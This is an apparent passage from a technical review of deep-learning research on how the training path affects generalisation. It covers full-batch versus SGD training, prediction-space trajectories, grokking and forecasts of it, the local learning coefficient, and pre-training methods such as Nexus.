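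Pakman and colleagues compared the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training data perfectly with the accuracy of gradient training. The advantage of gradient training generally shrank as the training set grew. This suggests that the 13-point gap from 16 images overstates the path's contribution in ordinary training, where datasets are much larger. But even 600 images are only about 1% of MNIST's training set, and the gap may have shrunk partly because two methods have less room to differ as both become more accurate.

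### Training without random batches

Peleg and Hein ran SGD with batches of two images, so their results don't show whether its advantage comes from following gradients or from the randomness of small batches. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and removed that randomness by computing every gradient over all 50,000 training images.

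| Training method | Updates | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| With gradient clipping as well | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| With a gradient penalty and larger steps as well | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| With the penalty computed on groups of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

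Clipping limits the length of the gradient, which shortens the largest steps but keeps their direction. With clipping, full-batch training reached a training loss similar to SGD's but still misclassified about 6% of held-out images, compared with about 4% for SGD. This is a generalisation gap at roughly matched loss, and Geiping and colleagues closed it with the penalty:

penalised loss = training loss + (step size / 4) × average over groups of ‖gradient on the group‖²

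The formula comes from earlier mathematical work showing that SGD with finite steps approximately follows a smooth descent on this penalised loss. A low penalty means the weights are close to optimal for each group of training images separately, as well as for the whole set. Adding the penalty to ordinary SGD made no significant difference (95.81%), as expected if SGD already favours such solutions.

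These runs still cropped and flipped the images at random. To remove that randomness too, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of each image in advance and kept them fixed. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same copies.

Random batches are therefore unnecessary for good generalisation on this task, but the training path still matters. Clipping, which changes only the steps, raised accuracy by 6.5 points, partly by improving the fit to the training set. The penalty closes the remaining gap by adding SGD's implicit bias to the loss as an explicit term. So the same kind of solution can come from either a particular training path or a different objective.

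### Comparing trajectories by their predictions

None of these experiments measures how different the trajectories are. Weights are a poor basis for comparison because two architectures may have different numbers of them. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023) instead compares the networks' predictions.

Each checkpoint is represented by the probabilities it gives to every class for every training image. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten classes, and the ten probabilities for an image must sum to one, so a checkpoint is a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. Any network that classifies the same images is also a point in this space, whatever its architecture.

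The distance between checkpoints u and v is the Bhattacharyya distance, averaged over the N images:

d(u, v) = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σ_c √(pᵤ(c) pᵥ(c))

Here pᵤ(c) is the probability that checkpoint u gives to class c for image n. If one checkpoint gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two classes and another gives 0.5 to each, the distance between the checkpoints for that image is about 0.11. The distance from a checkpoint to the correct labels is half its cross-entropy loss. Two checkpoints with equal training loss are therefore equally far from the correct labels, but they may be far from each other.

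Two runs can follow the same path at different speeds, so Mao and colleagues aligned runs by progress rather than by epoch. They measured progress along the shortest path from "ignorance", where every class has equal probability, to the correct labels, using a geometry in which the square roots of the probabilities are points on a sphere. A checkpoint's progress is the position of the nearest point on that path, from 0 at ignorance to 1 at the correct labels. With one image and two classes, giving the correct class a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a progress of about 0.59. The distance between two trajectories is the average distance between their checkpoints at equal progress.

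Mao and colleagues plotted the results with a variant of principal component analysis, which finds a few coordinates that preserve the distances between points as well as possible. In this variant, some coordinates reduce the squared distance between two points instead of adding to it, so networks that look far apart in a plot can have similar predictions. Mao and colleagues therefore based their analysis on the full set of distances.

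Mao and colleagues trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, optimiser, batch size, step size, weight penalty, data augmentation and random start, and saved 151,407 checkpoints. Three coordinates captured 76% of the structure in the distances between predictions on the training images, and 63% on the test images. This is a narrow range of paths for a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions. All the paths differed from the shortest one, along which every image would approach its correct label at the same rate. The researchers suggest that networks depart from the shortest path because they learn easy images early and confusing ones late.

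When Mao and colleagues grouped training trajectories by distance, the groups mostly matched architectures. The optimiser and batch size mattered next most. Among convolutional networks, runs with Adam resembled one another more than runs with SGD did, but fully connected networks and transformers showed no such separation by optimiser. Different random starts led to very similar trajectories. A larger ResNet followed much the same path as a smaller one but moved along it faster.

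Architecture also made a large difference to test error. Median test error was 39.7% for fully connected networks and 9.6% for the large ResNet, although their median training errors were 1.5% and 0.0%. This 30-point gap is far larger than the few-point differences Keskar and colleagues found between batch sizes.

### The case for the optimiser

The ranking of factors depends on the range of options tested for each. The architectures ranged from fully connected networks to transformers, while the optimisers were SGD, SGD with momentum, and Adam. A wider choice of optimisers or a narrower choice of architectures could change the ranking. Knowing that architecture matters most also doesn't help someone choose between two runs of the same architecture, since any difference between them must come from other factors.

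Some of Mao and colleagues' results suggest that the optimiser also has an effect. A minority of checkpoints lay far from the common region, and Adam produced most of the outlying checkpoints that appeared late in training. Mao and colleagues speculate that this may be related to Adam's higher test error on image classification.

Pascanu and colleagues make the opposing case in general terms. An architecture determines which functions a network could compute, but the optimiser determines which of them training reaches. Changing the optimiser can therefore change the range of functions a model can learn in practice, even when the architecture stays fixed. They treat the optimiser as a design choice alongside architecture and data, and argue that researchers should build optimisers that favour the properties they want in a solution.

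In an experiment by Peleg and Hein, the narrowest networks generalised less well than wider ones after training on a few images. When they trained a network of the same narrow width on 400 images, it fitted all of them and did much better on new images than the narrow networks trained on fewer. A network this narrow therefore has weights that generalise well, but SGD didn't find them from the smaller training set. Peleg and Hein ask whether a different optimiser could find them, and whether generalisation requires large networks with any optimiser or only with SGD.

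Pascanu and colleagues care about the kind of solution as well as its score, so similar test accuracy doesn't count against their argument. The volatility forecasts of Cortesi and colleagues fit this view, since changing the optimiser usually altered the predictions but barely changed the average error. But showing that optimisers can change the solution doesn't establish that the change is large or that it improves predictions on new data.

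### Results about cause and results about evidence

The guessing and full-batch experiments help show whether the training path causes the difference, because they change how training finds a solution while keeping the architecture and data fixed. Peleg and Hein also ran a more direct test by starting SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already classified every training image correctly, yet further training improved their test accuracy in almost all cases. They ended with about the same accuracy and normalised loss as networks trained from ordinary starting points. The improvement must have come from the steps SGD took after the network had fitted the training set, so it could not have shown up in training accuracy.

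Mao and colleagues' work is mainly relevant to using the training path as evidence. Progress towards the correct training labels was closely related to test error across checkpoints (R² = 0.88, where 1 is a perfect fit). But the checkpoints came from every stage of training, and networks usually improve on both measures as they train, so we can infer little from this about runs with equal training loss.

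Networks whose predictions differ on the training images tend to differ in a similar way on new ones. Ten coordinates computed from training predictions alone captured 52% of the structure in the distances between the networks' test predictions, compared with 56% for ten coordinates computed from the test predictions themselves. Much of this probably reflects architecture, which a researcher knows without looking at the trajectory.

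Networks can also differ greatly in ways that their predictions on training images don't show. Mao and colleagues found that networks that had first memorised random labels soon joined the same paths as other networks once they trained on the correct labels. Liu and colleagues found that, under plain SGD, starting this way lowered ResNet18's test accuracy by 29 points. Every network that fits the training set ends with predictions close to the correct labels on those images, so its trajectory on them must approach those of the other networks, even if its predictions on new images are much worse.

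## When test loss changes after training loss has stopped falling

Two checkpoints from the same run can differ as much as two separate runs, even when both classify every training example correctly. In grokking, the best-known case, test accuracy stays low long after training accuracy reaches 100%, then rises steeply.

### The original experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. Their main example is division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 keeps only the remainder after dividing by 97, and x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. So 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. The table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, and the network trained on a random half of them. Each number was shown as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn how the numbers relate only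 from the entries it trained on.

Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Accuracy on the held-out half stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to approach 100%. Test loss rose between about step 100 and step 100,000, then fell. The common rule of stopping when test loss starts to rise would have produced a network that had learned almost nothing that generalized.

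The delay before networks generalise depends heavily on the amount of training data. When networks learned to combine permutations of five objects from 25% to 30% of the full table of combinations, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With larger training sets, training and test accuracy tended to rise together. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y, networks never generalised within the step limit, even when trained on 95% of the table.

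### What changes during the delay

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113, and its test accuracy approached 100% after about 10,000 epochs. Every update used the whole training set, so noise from random batches can't explain the delay.

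The finished network converts the inputs a and b into sines and cosines and combines them with the trigonometric identities for sums of angles. It scores each candidate answer c with, approximately, a weighted sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

over five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the correct answer. A single frequency would barely separate that answer from some wrong ones: at k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. With all five weighted equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 against 5 for the correct one. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's outputs raised its loss considerably, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%.

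Nanda and colleagues used these frequencies to build two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before behaviour changes abruptly. Restricted loss is the loss when the outputs keep only the key frequencies. Excluded loss is the training loss when the outputs keep everything except those frequencies. Memorisation spreads over many frequencies, so removing the five key ones barely affects it, but the trigonometric method fails without them.

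| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat, high | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

For 8,000 epochs, the network was building the general method while both ordinary losses stayed flat. Test loss dropped only once the network began to shed what it had memorised. Excluded loss needs no held-out data, so the checkpoints and training examples contained evidence of the change. But computing it requires the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that researchers usually derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and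 colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't predict when the transition will happen.

### Why the weights keep moving

Training in these experiments usually includes weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. It has roughly the effect of minimising

training loss + (α / 2) × (weight norm)²

where the weight norm is the length of the weight vector and α sets the strength of the pull. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that this penalty drives grokking. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can lower its loss further by enlarging its outputs. That normally takes larger weights, which the penalty discourages. Training therefore favours the more efficient solution, meaning the one that needs less weight norm for the same outputs.

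Suppose a memorising solution and a general one both have a margin of 10 on every training example, so their training losses are equal and nearly zero. If the memorising solution requires a squared norm of 1,000 and the general one requires 400, then with α = 0.0001 their penalties are 0.05 and 0.02. The optimiser can therefore still reduce the total loss by moving from the memorising solution to the general one. The improvement in test loss is delayed if the general solution is more efficient but slower to learn.

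Varma and colleagues derived predictions from how efficiency should depend on the amount of training data. A memorising solution needs more weight norm as the training set grows because it must store each new example, while a general solution already covers new examples and needs no more. Memorising should therefore be more efficient than generalising below some critical dataset size.

They tested this by taking networks that had completely learned addition modulo 113 and training them further on a small part of the same data. The networks already made no errors on this data, but when it was below a critical size, their test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. As predicted, the strength of weight decay did not affect the critical size. Near that size, at least 6 of 200 networks trained from scratch ended with a late rise to middling test accuracy. These results are good evidence for the efficiency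 account. They also show that training past zero error doesn't always help, because the weights drift towards efficient solutions, which generalise well only if the training set is large enough.

Weight decay does not fully explain grokking, because the million-step run of Power and colleagues grokked without it. Nanda and colleagues, however, saw no grokking on modular arithmetic without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. Varma and colleagues suspect that the implicit bias of gradient descent can have the same effect as weight decay, but more slowly.

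### How equal the training losses are

Researchers usually describe grokking in terms of accuracy, which hides differences in loss. For example, raising the margin from 5 to 10 cuts the cross-entropy loss about 150-fold, though both losses look like zero on a linear scale. According to Varma and colleagues, gradient descent further lowers the near-zero training loss as the general solution replaces the memorising one.

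Checkpoints from before and after the transition are therefore not a clean example of equal training loss with unequal test loss. Plotting the training loss on a logarithmic scale might show that it was still falling, but not why, since the loss also falls when a memorising network merely enlarges its outputs.

Weight decay also complicates the comparison, because checkpoints with exactly the same training loss can differ in the quantity the optimiser is reducing, which includes a penalty on large weights. This difference would be visible in their weight norms, without any record of the training steps between them.

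### Looking for early warning

Just after a network memorises its training data, its test accuracy is low whether or not it will generalise later. Held-out data therefore show when a network has grokked, but may not help predict whether it will. An early sign in the training trajectory could help a researcher decide which runs to continue, even when held-out data are plentiful.

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, looked for a warning in the training loss itself. They trained transformers on modular arithmetic over a grid of step sizes and weight-decay strengths. For each run they took the training loss over the first 400 steps, filtered out the slow trend and computed the energy of the remaining oscillations:

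energy = ∫ |F(ω)|² dω

Here F(ω) is the strength of the oscillation at frequency ω. The pattern of energy across the grid resembled that of test accuracy at step 10,000, which suggests that 4% of the training could indicate which settings are worth pursuing. But the comparison shows only that two maps look similar, and it gives no error rate for the predictions. Step size and weight decay can affect both the oscillations and the outcome, so the method may not distinguish two runs with the same settings. Notsawo and colleagues also counted a run as grokking whenever it generalised, even without a long delay.

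Weight norm is another possible warning sign, since it falls as the efficient solution takes over. *ILDR* (2026) objects that the fall typically comes at or after the transition, which is too late. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, the sum of squared weights was already declining during circuit formation, but it dropped sharply only as test loss improved.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) estimates the time left until grokking from spectral entropy, which is low when a few directions dominate a matrix. It models the remaining time as a constant times (H − H*)^1.65, where H is the current entropy and H* is a threshold. Across ten runs with different random seeds, this formula explained about 54% of the variance. The paper reports an average warning of about 12,000 steps, counted from the first step at which the prediction was within 20% of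 the truth. Someone watching a run couldn't identify that step without already knowing when the network will grok. The fit used only runs that grokked, so it doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) counted false alarms, using 466 grokking runs on modular arithmetic and MNIST. On MNIST, a forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on new random seeds, about 60% of the grokking delay. It raised no alarms in runs where the network had settled on the wrong structure. Howe then tested forecasters on runs where interventions had broken the usual link between weight norm and generalisation. The median warning from weight norm alone fell to zero, and the combined forecaster also failed, but a probe of the network's internal representations still gave thousands of steps of warning.

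The results for modular arithmetic were worse. No forecaster kept its false-alarm rate within 5%, because some runs that never generalised showed more signs of progress than successful runs did before their transition. Another signal had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms in new runs. The preprint has a single author. Its negative results seem more instructive than its best lead times, because they suggest that a measurement can predict grokking well under one training recipe and stop working when the recipe changes.

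Howe also studied 30 small transformers trained with identical settings on an artificial language. The networks learned, fairly suddenly, to continue a repeated sequence by copying what had followed it earlier. A component that attends to the previous token formed first, and when it formed predicted the order in which the networks learned to copy (rank correlation 0.977), with a median warning of 975 steps. A threshold on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. In a second language, where the previous token was useful in its own right, the same component formed in all ten runs in which copying was impossible, so an alarm based on it alone would have been wrong in all ten.

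### The local learning coefficient

Key frequencies exist only for particular arithmetic tasks, so researchers have looked for a measure that applies to any network. The local learning coefficient, or LLC, describes how quickly the volume of low-loss weights around a solution shrinks as the limit on the loss tightens. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the solution's. For small ε, leaving out a logarithmic factor,

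V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant and the exponent λ is the LLC. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) contrasts this exponent, which belongs to one solution, with the corresponding quantity for a whole model in singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of models with redundant weights.

Suppose a network has two weights, and moving them by (a, b) raises the loss by a² + b². The low-loss region is a disc with an area proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss rises by ½(2a + b)², as in the opening two-weight example, the region is a strip with a width proportional to √ε, and λ = ½. If it rises by a⁴, λ = ¼. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks these regions by factors of 100, 10 and about 3. Every zero-loss solution in the opening example has an LLC of ½, so the LLC can't be used to choose between them.

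In the Bayesian theory, when two regions have comparable training loss and there are n examples, the region with the lower local learning coefficient (LLC) is more probable by a factor of roughly n^(difference in LLC). With 1,000 examples and a difference of 2, that factor is about a million. But SGD does not sample from a Bayesian posterior, so the theory alone doesn't establish that training will reach the more probable region. Unlike many sharpness measures, the LLC doesn't change when the parameters are rescaled in a way that leaves the function unchanged.

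Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, estimated the LLC throughout 100 runs on addition modulo 53, using only the training examples. The networks had two layers, with hidden units that square their inputs. The LLC rose to a peak before the networks generalised, then declined as test accuracy climbed, while training accuracy barely changed. The trace of the Hessian, a standard measure of the loss surface's curvature, followed almost the same course until grokking was over, so the LLC had no clear advantage over it for detecting the transition. Afterwards, the LLC kept falling while the trace began to rise.

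Comparing LLC values between architectures is harder. Wider networks finished with higher LLCs even though networks of every width generalised. The formulas of Cullen and colleagues also don't predict the decline. For this network, they give an LLC of at most about 27,000 for the memorising solution, treating the first layer as fixed, and about 81,000 for a typical solution after the network has learned general features. Cullen and colleagues accept that trained networks may have LLCs below 81,000, so the evidence for a decline comes from the measurements.

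Another set of experiments used tasks with two valid generalisations. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, such as performing one permutation after another. Researchers trained 10,000 small networks on only the pairs that two 24-element groups combine in the same way. About 93% of the networks learned neither group's complete combination table, 6.5% learned the table for permutations of four objects, and 0.5% learned the other group's table.

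Networks that learned the more common table tended to end with a lower LLC, training loss and weight norm, but many that learned neither table also had a low LLC and training loss. The LLC was more informative when followed within a single training run. In experiments with larger groups, it dropped sharply as test accuracy rose whenever a network learned either table. Of the complexity measures compared, it most closely tracked the gap between training and test accuracy.

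Final LLC correlated strongly with final training loss across the 10,000 networks, which surprised both the experimenters and people who commented on the work. Within one run, the LLC often rises as training loss falls, because solutions with lower loss tend to be more complex. One commenter would have expected the LLC to correlate with test loss instead. The correlation also means that the networks had different training losses, so the experiment can't show that the LLC provides information that training loss lacks.

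The same researchers tested when it becomes fixed which table a network learns. They made small random changes to the weights at successive checkpoints and resumed training from each one. The changes stopped affecting the outcome well before predictions on the test set showed which table the network would learn, so the weights already determined the result. Using this test as a practical warning takes a lot of compute, since each check requires training the network again from the checkpoint.

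### Grokking on other kinds of data

Grokking can also occur on non-arithmetic tasks and in models other than neural networks. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) eliminated it on algorithmic data and induced it on images, language and molecules by starting from very large weights. With such weights, the network memorises quickly, but weight decay takes a long time to shrink them to a size that generalises. Delays produced this way are weak evidence that ordinary training on such data involves grokking. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) also found grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes, and induced it on algorithmic data by adding input dimensions with spurious information.

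*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) studies grokking in small language-like tasks, including translating commands into sequences of actions. It defines the start of grokking as the first of three consecutive evaluations with at least 98% test accuracy. Without such a rule, a brief spike in accuracy at a large step size could be mistaken for grokking and distort the measured warning time.

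The evidence from large language models is less direct. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights. They reported that the loss on different groups of training text settled at different times and that accuracy on matched benchmark questions jumped later, which they called "local" grokking. But they had grouped the questions by when the model's answers became consistently correct, so each group's accuracy had to jump near that point. The length of the delay therefore depends on how they matched questions to training text, which they did by similarity.

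Li and colleagues also recorded which of the model's specialised subnetworks, called experts, each training text passed through. After the loss on a text had settled, its route became more like those of other texts, and this similarity correlated strongly with benchmark scores across checkpoints. But the sample was only ten checkpoints from one run and, as with Mao and colleagues' checkpoints, the correlation may only reflect how long the model had been trained.

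## Language models with equal pre-training loss

Most of the networks described so far trained on the same examples many times, which let them memorise those examples. Large language models usually start with pre-training, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast body of text. Pre-training uses most of that text about once, so the training loss mostly measures how well the model predicts text it has not yet trained on.

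### What a single pass changes

The pre-training loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.6 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.20.

Each training step computes the loss on a batch before using it to update the weights. If the model has never trained on that text, this loss is an unbiased estimate of its loss on new text from the same source. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) point out in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that the gap between the loss on the training text and the loss on the whole source is typically small for language models. A training log therefore already contains a good estimate of test loss, and other measurements of the trajectory can improve that estimate only a little. This no longer holds when developers run short of text and repeat it.

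Two language models with equal pre-training loss will thus usually perform equally well on new text from the same source. It is unclear whether they will also perform equally well on downstream tasks, such as solving maths problems or writing code. Pre-training may be what D'Amour and colleagues call underspecified, meaning that many models do equally well on the pre-training data but behave differently on other tasks.

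The loss can't reach zero, because no model can predict text perfectly. "She opened the" could continue with "door", "letter" or many other words. The lowest possible loss is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the next token is even when the true probabilities are known. Nobody knows the entropy of real text, so we can't tell whether two real models with equal loss have reached that minimum.

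### Ties at the lowest possible loss

Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by generating their own text from a random grammar, a hidden Markov model (which produces words from a sequence of hidden states) and an existing language model restricted to 2,000 tokens. They could calculate the true probabilities for each source, which gave minimum losses of 3.196, 3.758 and 1.865. They could also generate unlimited text, so overfitting was not a concern. Their models filled in a missing token instead of predicting the next one.

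The downstream tasks required the models to identify something the text doesn't state directly, such as a symbol in the grammar's parse tree. In most comparisons, Liu and colleagues froze the pre-trained network and trained only a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its internal representations. They found three ways that models with nearly the same pre-training loss can differ.

The simplest method was to keep training after the pre-training loss had levelled off. Downstream accuracy continued to rise, by 1.6 points on the grammar and 4.0 points on the hidden Markov model in two closely followed runs. This resembles grokking, except that the models had nothing to memorise.

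Larger models also had higher probe accuracy than smaller ones at almost the same loss. The gain was 6.9 points on the grammar, 4.5 on the hidden Markov model and 2.0 on the text from the language model.

For the third comparison, Liu and colleagues added a training objective meant to worsen downstream performance without raising the pre-training loss. They compared the resulting network with a network of the same size (235 million weights) trained normally with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. They also scored a hypothetical "look-up table", whose internal representation is just the list of true probabilities.

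| Model of the grammar text | Pre-training loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table makes the best possible predictions but has the least useful representations, so predicting text well isn't enough to explain why pre-trained models transfer to other tasks. Like the earlier experiment that started SGD from memorised random labels, the adversarial result proves that a bad solution exists but doesn't show that ordinary training would reach it. The comparison of training lengths is more relevant to practice, though its effects are smaller.

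Liu and colleagues explain all three results by flatness, which they measure with the trace of the Hessian. Their argument starts from the fact that gradient noise in language modelling never disappears. Suppose a model with one weight w predicts that a coin will land heads with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−w). The gradient on one toss is p − 1 for heads and p for tails. If p is the coin's true probability, the gradients average to zero, but their variance is p(1 − p), which is also the curvature of the average loss.

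The same equality holds for any model that has learned the true probabilities, so the noise is strongest in the directions where the loss is most curved. Liu and colleagues prove that this noise makes SGD drift along the set of lowest-loss solutions towards those with a smaller Hessian trace. The drift is slow, taking a number of steps proportional to 1 / (step size)².

The measurements fit this account. On a third grammar task, the normally trained network had a trace of 8.01 and an accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 19.34 and 50.2% for the adversarial one. Among models with nearly equal loss, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as size increased, while accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. But the proof covers SGD and the experiments used AdamW, and Liu and colleagues did not vary flatness alone to test whether accuracy changed with it. The trace also depends only on the final weights, so using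 it to choose between two models wouldn't require their training records.

### Fine-tuned models with different strategies

Ties can also appear after pre-training, when developers fine-tune a model by training it further on a specific task. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied text classifiers fine-tuned on three tasks, including judging whether one sentence implies another. They measured the test loss along straight lines in weight space between pairs of classifiers. On each task the classifiers formed clusters, with the loss staying low along lines within a cluster and rising sharply along lines between clusters.

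The clusters matched different strategies. On test sentences designed to tell these strategies apart, models in one cluster behaved as if word order didn't matter, while models in the other relied on syntax. A classifier that ignores word order would wrongly label "the doctor visited the lawyer" as implying "the lawyer visited the doctor".

Such a difference may barely show up on an ordinary test set, where both strategies usually give the right answer. The straight-line test can show that two models belong to different clusters, again using only their final weights. Finding out which cluster handles word order correctly requires testing the models on a few well-chosen sentences.

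### Solutions near the best weights for each source

Liu and colleagues left open whether an optimiser could exploit these ties in a realistic language model. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to do this using a different geometric idea. Pre-training text comes from many sources, such as web pages, code and mathematics. Each source has its own loss and its own minimiser, meaning the weights that make that loss lowest. Training minimises the average of these losses, and the resulting weights might be close to every source's minimiser or a compromise between minimisers that are far apart.

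Chen and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the loss on source k is

Lₖ(θ) = (a/2) ‖θ − θₖ‖² + c

where θ is the weights, θₖ is the source's minimiser, a is the curvature and c is the lowest loss the source can reach in that region of weight space. They treat the K sources and the downstream task as independent draws from one distribution, whose minimisers have variance σ². Training ends at the mean of the sources' minimisers. On average, this gives

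training loss = c + (a/2)(1 − 1/K) σ²

downstream loss = c + (a/2)(1 + 1/K) σ²

The training loss is lower because the weights have adapted to the K sources but not to the new task. Subtracting one from the other gives

downstream loss = training loss + (a/K) σ²

When two regions have equal training loss, the one whose minimisers are closer together therefore has the lower downstream loss. In an example with one weight, two sources and a = 2, each task's minimiser is equally likely to be at either of two positions.

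| | Minimisers far apart | Minimisers close together |
|---|---|---|
| Possible positions | −1 or 1 | −0.2 or 0.2 |
| Variance σ² | 1 | 0.04 |
| Lowest loss c | 1.00 | 1.48 |
| Expected training loss | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Expected downstream loss | 2.50 | 1.54 |

Under the formula, the advantage also shrinks as the number of sources grows. With 50 sources instead of two, the extra downstream loss would be 0.04 in the first region and 0.0016 in the second. Chen and colleagues say that real pre-training typically has more than 50 sources. A benchmark of school maths problems is also not a random draw from the sources of a pre-training set, so the theorem is more useful as a motivation for the method than as a prediction of its results.

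### How Nexus updates the weights

Finding every source's minimiser during training would be far too expensive. Chen and colleagues instead try to make the gradients of different sources point in similar directions, as measured by their cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular, −1 for opposite). Their method, Nexus, has two loops:

1. Copy the current weights.
2. Take a small step on the copy using one batch, with the gradient scaled to a fixed length. Repeat for the next few batches, each time computing the gradient at the copy's new position.
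3. Subtract the copy's final weights from the original weights, and give the difference to an ordinary optimiser such as AdamW as if it were a gradient.
4. Update the original weights and start again with a new copy.

Ordinary training would compute all of these gradients at the same weights. Moving between batches matters because the second gradient then depends on the first step. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients on two batches, H₂ the matrix of second derivatives on the second batch, and γ the size of the inner step. Leaving out the scaling, the second gradient is approximately

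g₂ − γ H₂ g₁

Averaging over the two possible orders of the batches, the total is

g₁ + g₂ − (γ/2) ∇(g₁ · g₂)

Stepping against this total lowers both losses and increases g₁ · g₂, which is larger when the gradients point in similar directions. But g₁ · g₂ can also grow because the gradients get longer. Nexus prevents this by scaling each gradient to a fixed length, which adds an error term. A version without the scaling reduced the pre-training loss much more slowly.

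In practice, the inner loop uses consecutive batches, which usually contain text from different sources. Nexus needs no extra gradient calculations, and training took 2.5% longer for the larger of the two models that Chen and colleagues timed.

The argument connecting similar gradients to nearby minimisers has a weakness when there are two sources. Chen and colleagues bound the distance between minimisers using the cosine similarity of the gradients at a point where the average gradient is zero. With two sources, the gradients at such a point must cancel, so their cosine similarity is −1 however close the minimisers are. Cosine similarity therefore can't distinguish nearby minimisers from distant ones at that point, though it may be informative before training converges.

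A second argument concerns the training path directly. If the weights follow the pre-training gradient g in infinitesimal steps, and g_T is the gradient of the downstream loss, then

change in downstream loss / change in pre-training loss = (g_T · g) / ‖g‖²

Two runs can reduce the pre-training loss by the same amount but the downstream loss by different amounts. If the ratio of downstream loss reduction to pre-training loss reduction is 0.01 higher throughout one run while the pre-training loss falls from 10 to 1.6, that run's downstream loss ends 0.084 lower than the other's. Computing this ratio requires the downstream gradient, which ordinary training logs don't contain.

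### Results for a model with 3 billion weights

Chen and colleagues trained models with up to about 3 billion weights, using the same settings with and without Nexus. In the main comparison, the largest model trained on 110 billion tokens. The pre-training loss was 1.606 with AdamW alone and 1.602 with Nexus added. On a separate private collection of text, Nexus lowered the loss from 1.302 to 1.290.

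The best-known result is on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, where accuracy rose from 44% to 59%. This is a gain of 15 percentage points, or about a third more problems solved, although Chen and colleagues describe it as a 15% improvement. Accuracy rose by 8 points on a harder maths test and 4 on a coding test. Accuracy did not change on two of the eight benchmarks, and it fell by 3.2 points on another, a set of difficult science questions. The average gain was 3.2 points.

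They repeated the comparison under other conditions. The following figures are for the 3-billion-weight model, with AdamW alone first and Nexus second.

| Condition | Pre-training loss | Change in GSM8K loss | GSM8K accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 1.606, 1.602 | −0.032 | 44%, 59% | 37.1%, 40.3% |
| Twice as many tokens | 1.591, 1.588 | −0.016 | 54%, 62% | 38.0%, 41.7% |
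| Cosine schedule | 1.526, 1.528 | −0.043 | 60%, 59% | 41.0%, 43.4% |
| 40% maths text, up from 10% | 1.336, 1.339 | −0.054 | 64%, 70% | 40.6%, 44.4% |
| 70% maths text | 1.033, 1.040 | −0.029 | 77%, 76% | 41.7%, 44.1% |
| Public training data | 1.330, 1.338 | +0.014 | 44%, 47% | 39.0%, 41.2% |

In the main comparison, the step size stayed constant for most of training and fell at the end, while the cosine schedule lowers it gradually throughout. Changing only the schedule removed the gain on GSM8K. The average gain varies much less, staying between 2.2 and 3.8 points in every row.

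Chen and colleagues trained the 3-billion-weight model twice with each method and a smaller model three times, keeping the data in the same order each time. For the larger model, average accuracy was 37.4% with AdamW and 40.3% with Nexus, and runs with the same method differed by well under a point. They report only average accuracy for these repeats, so the 15-point gain on GSM8K has no error bar.

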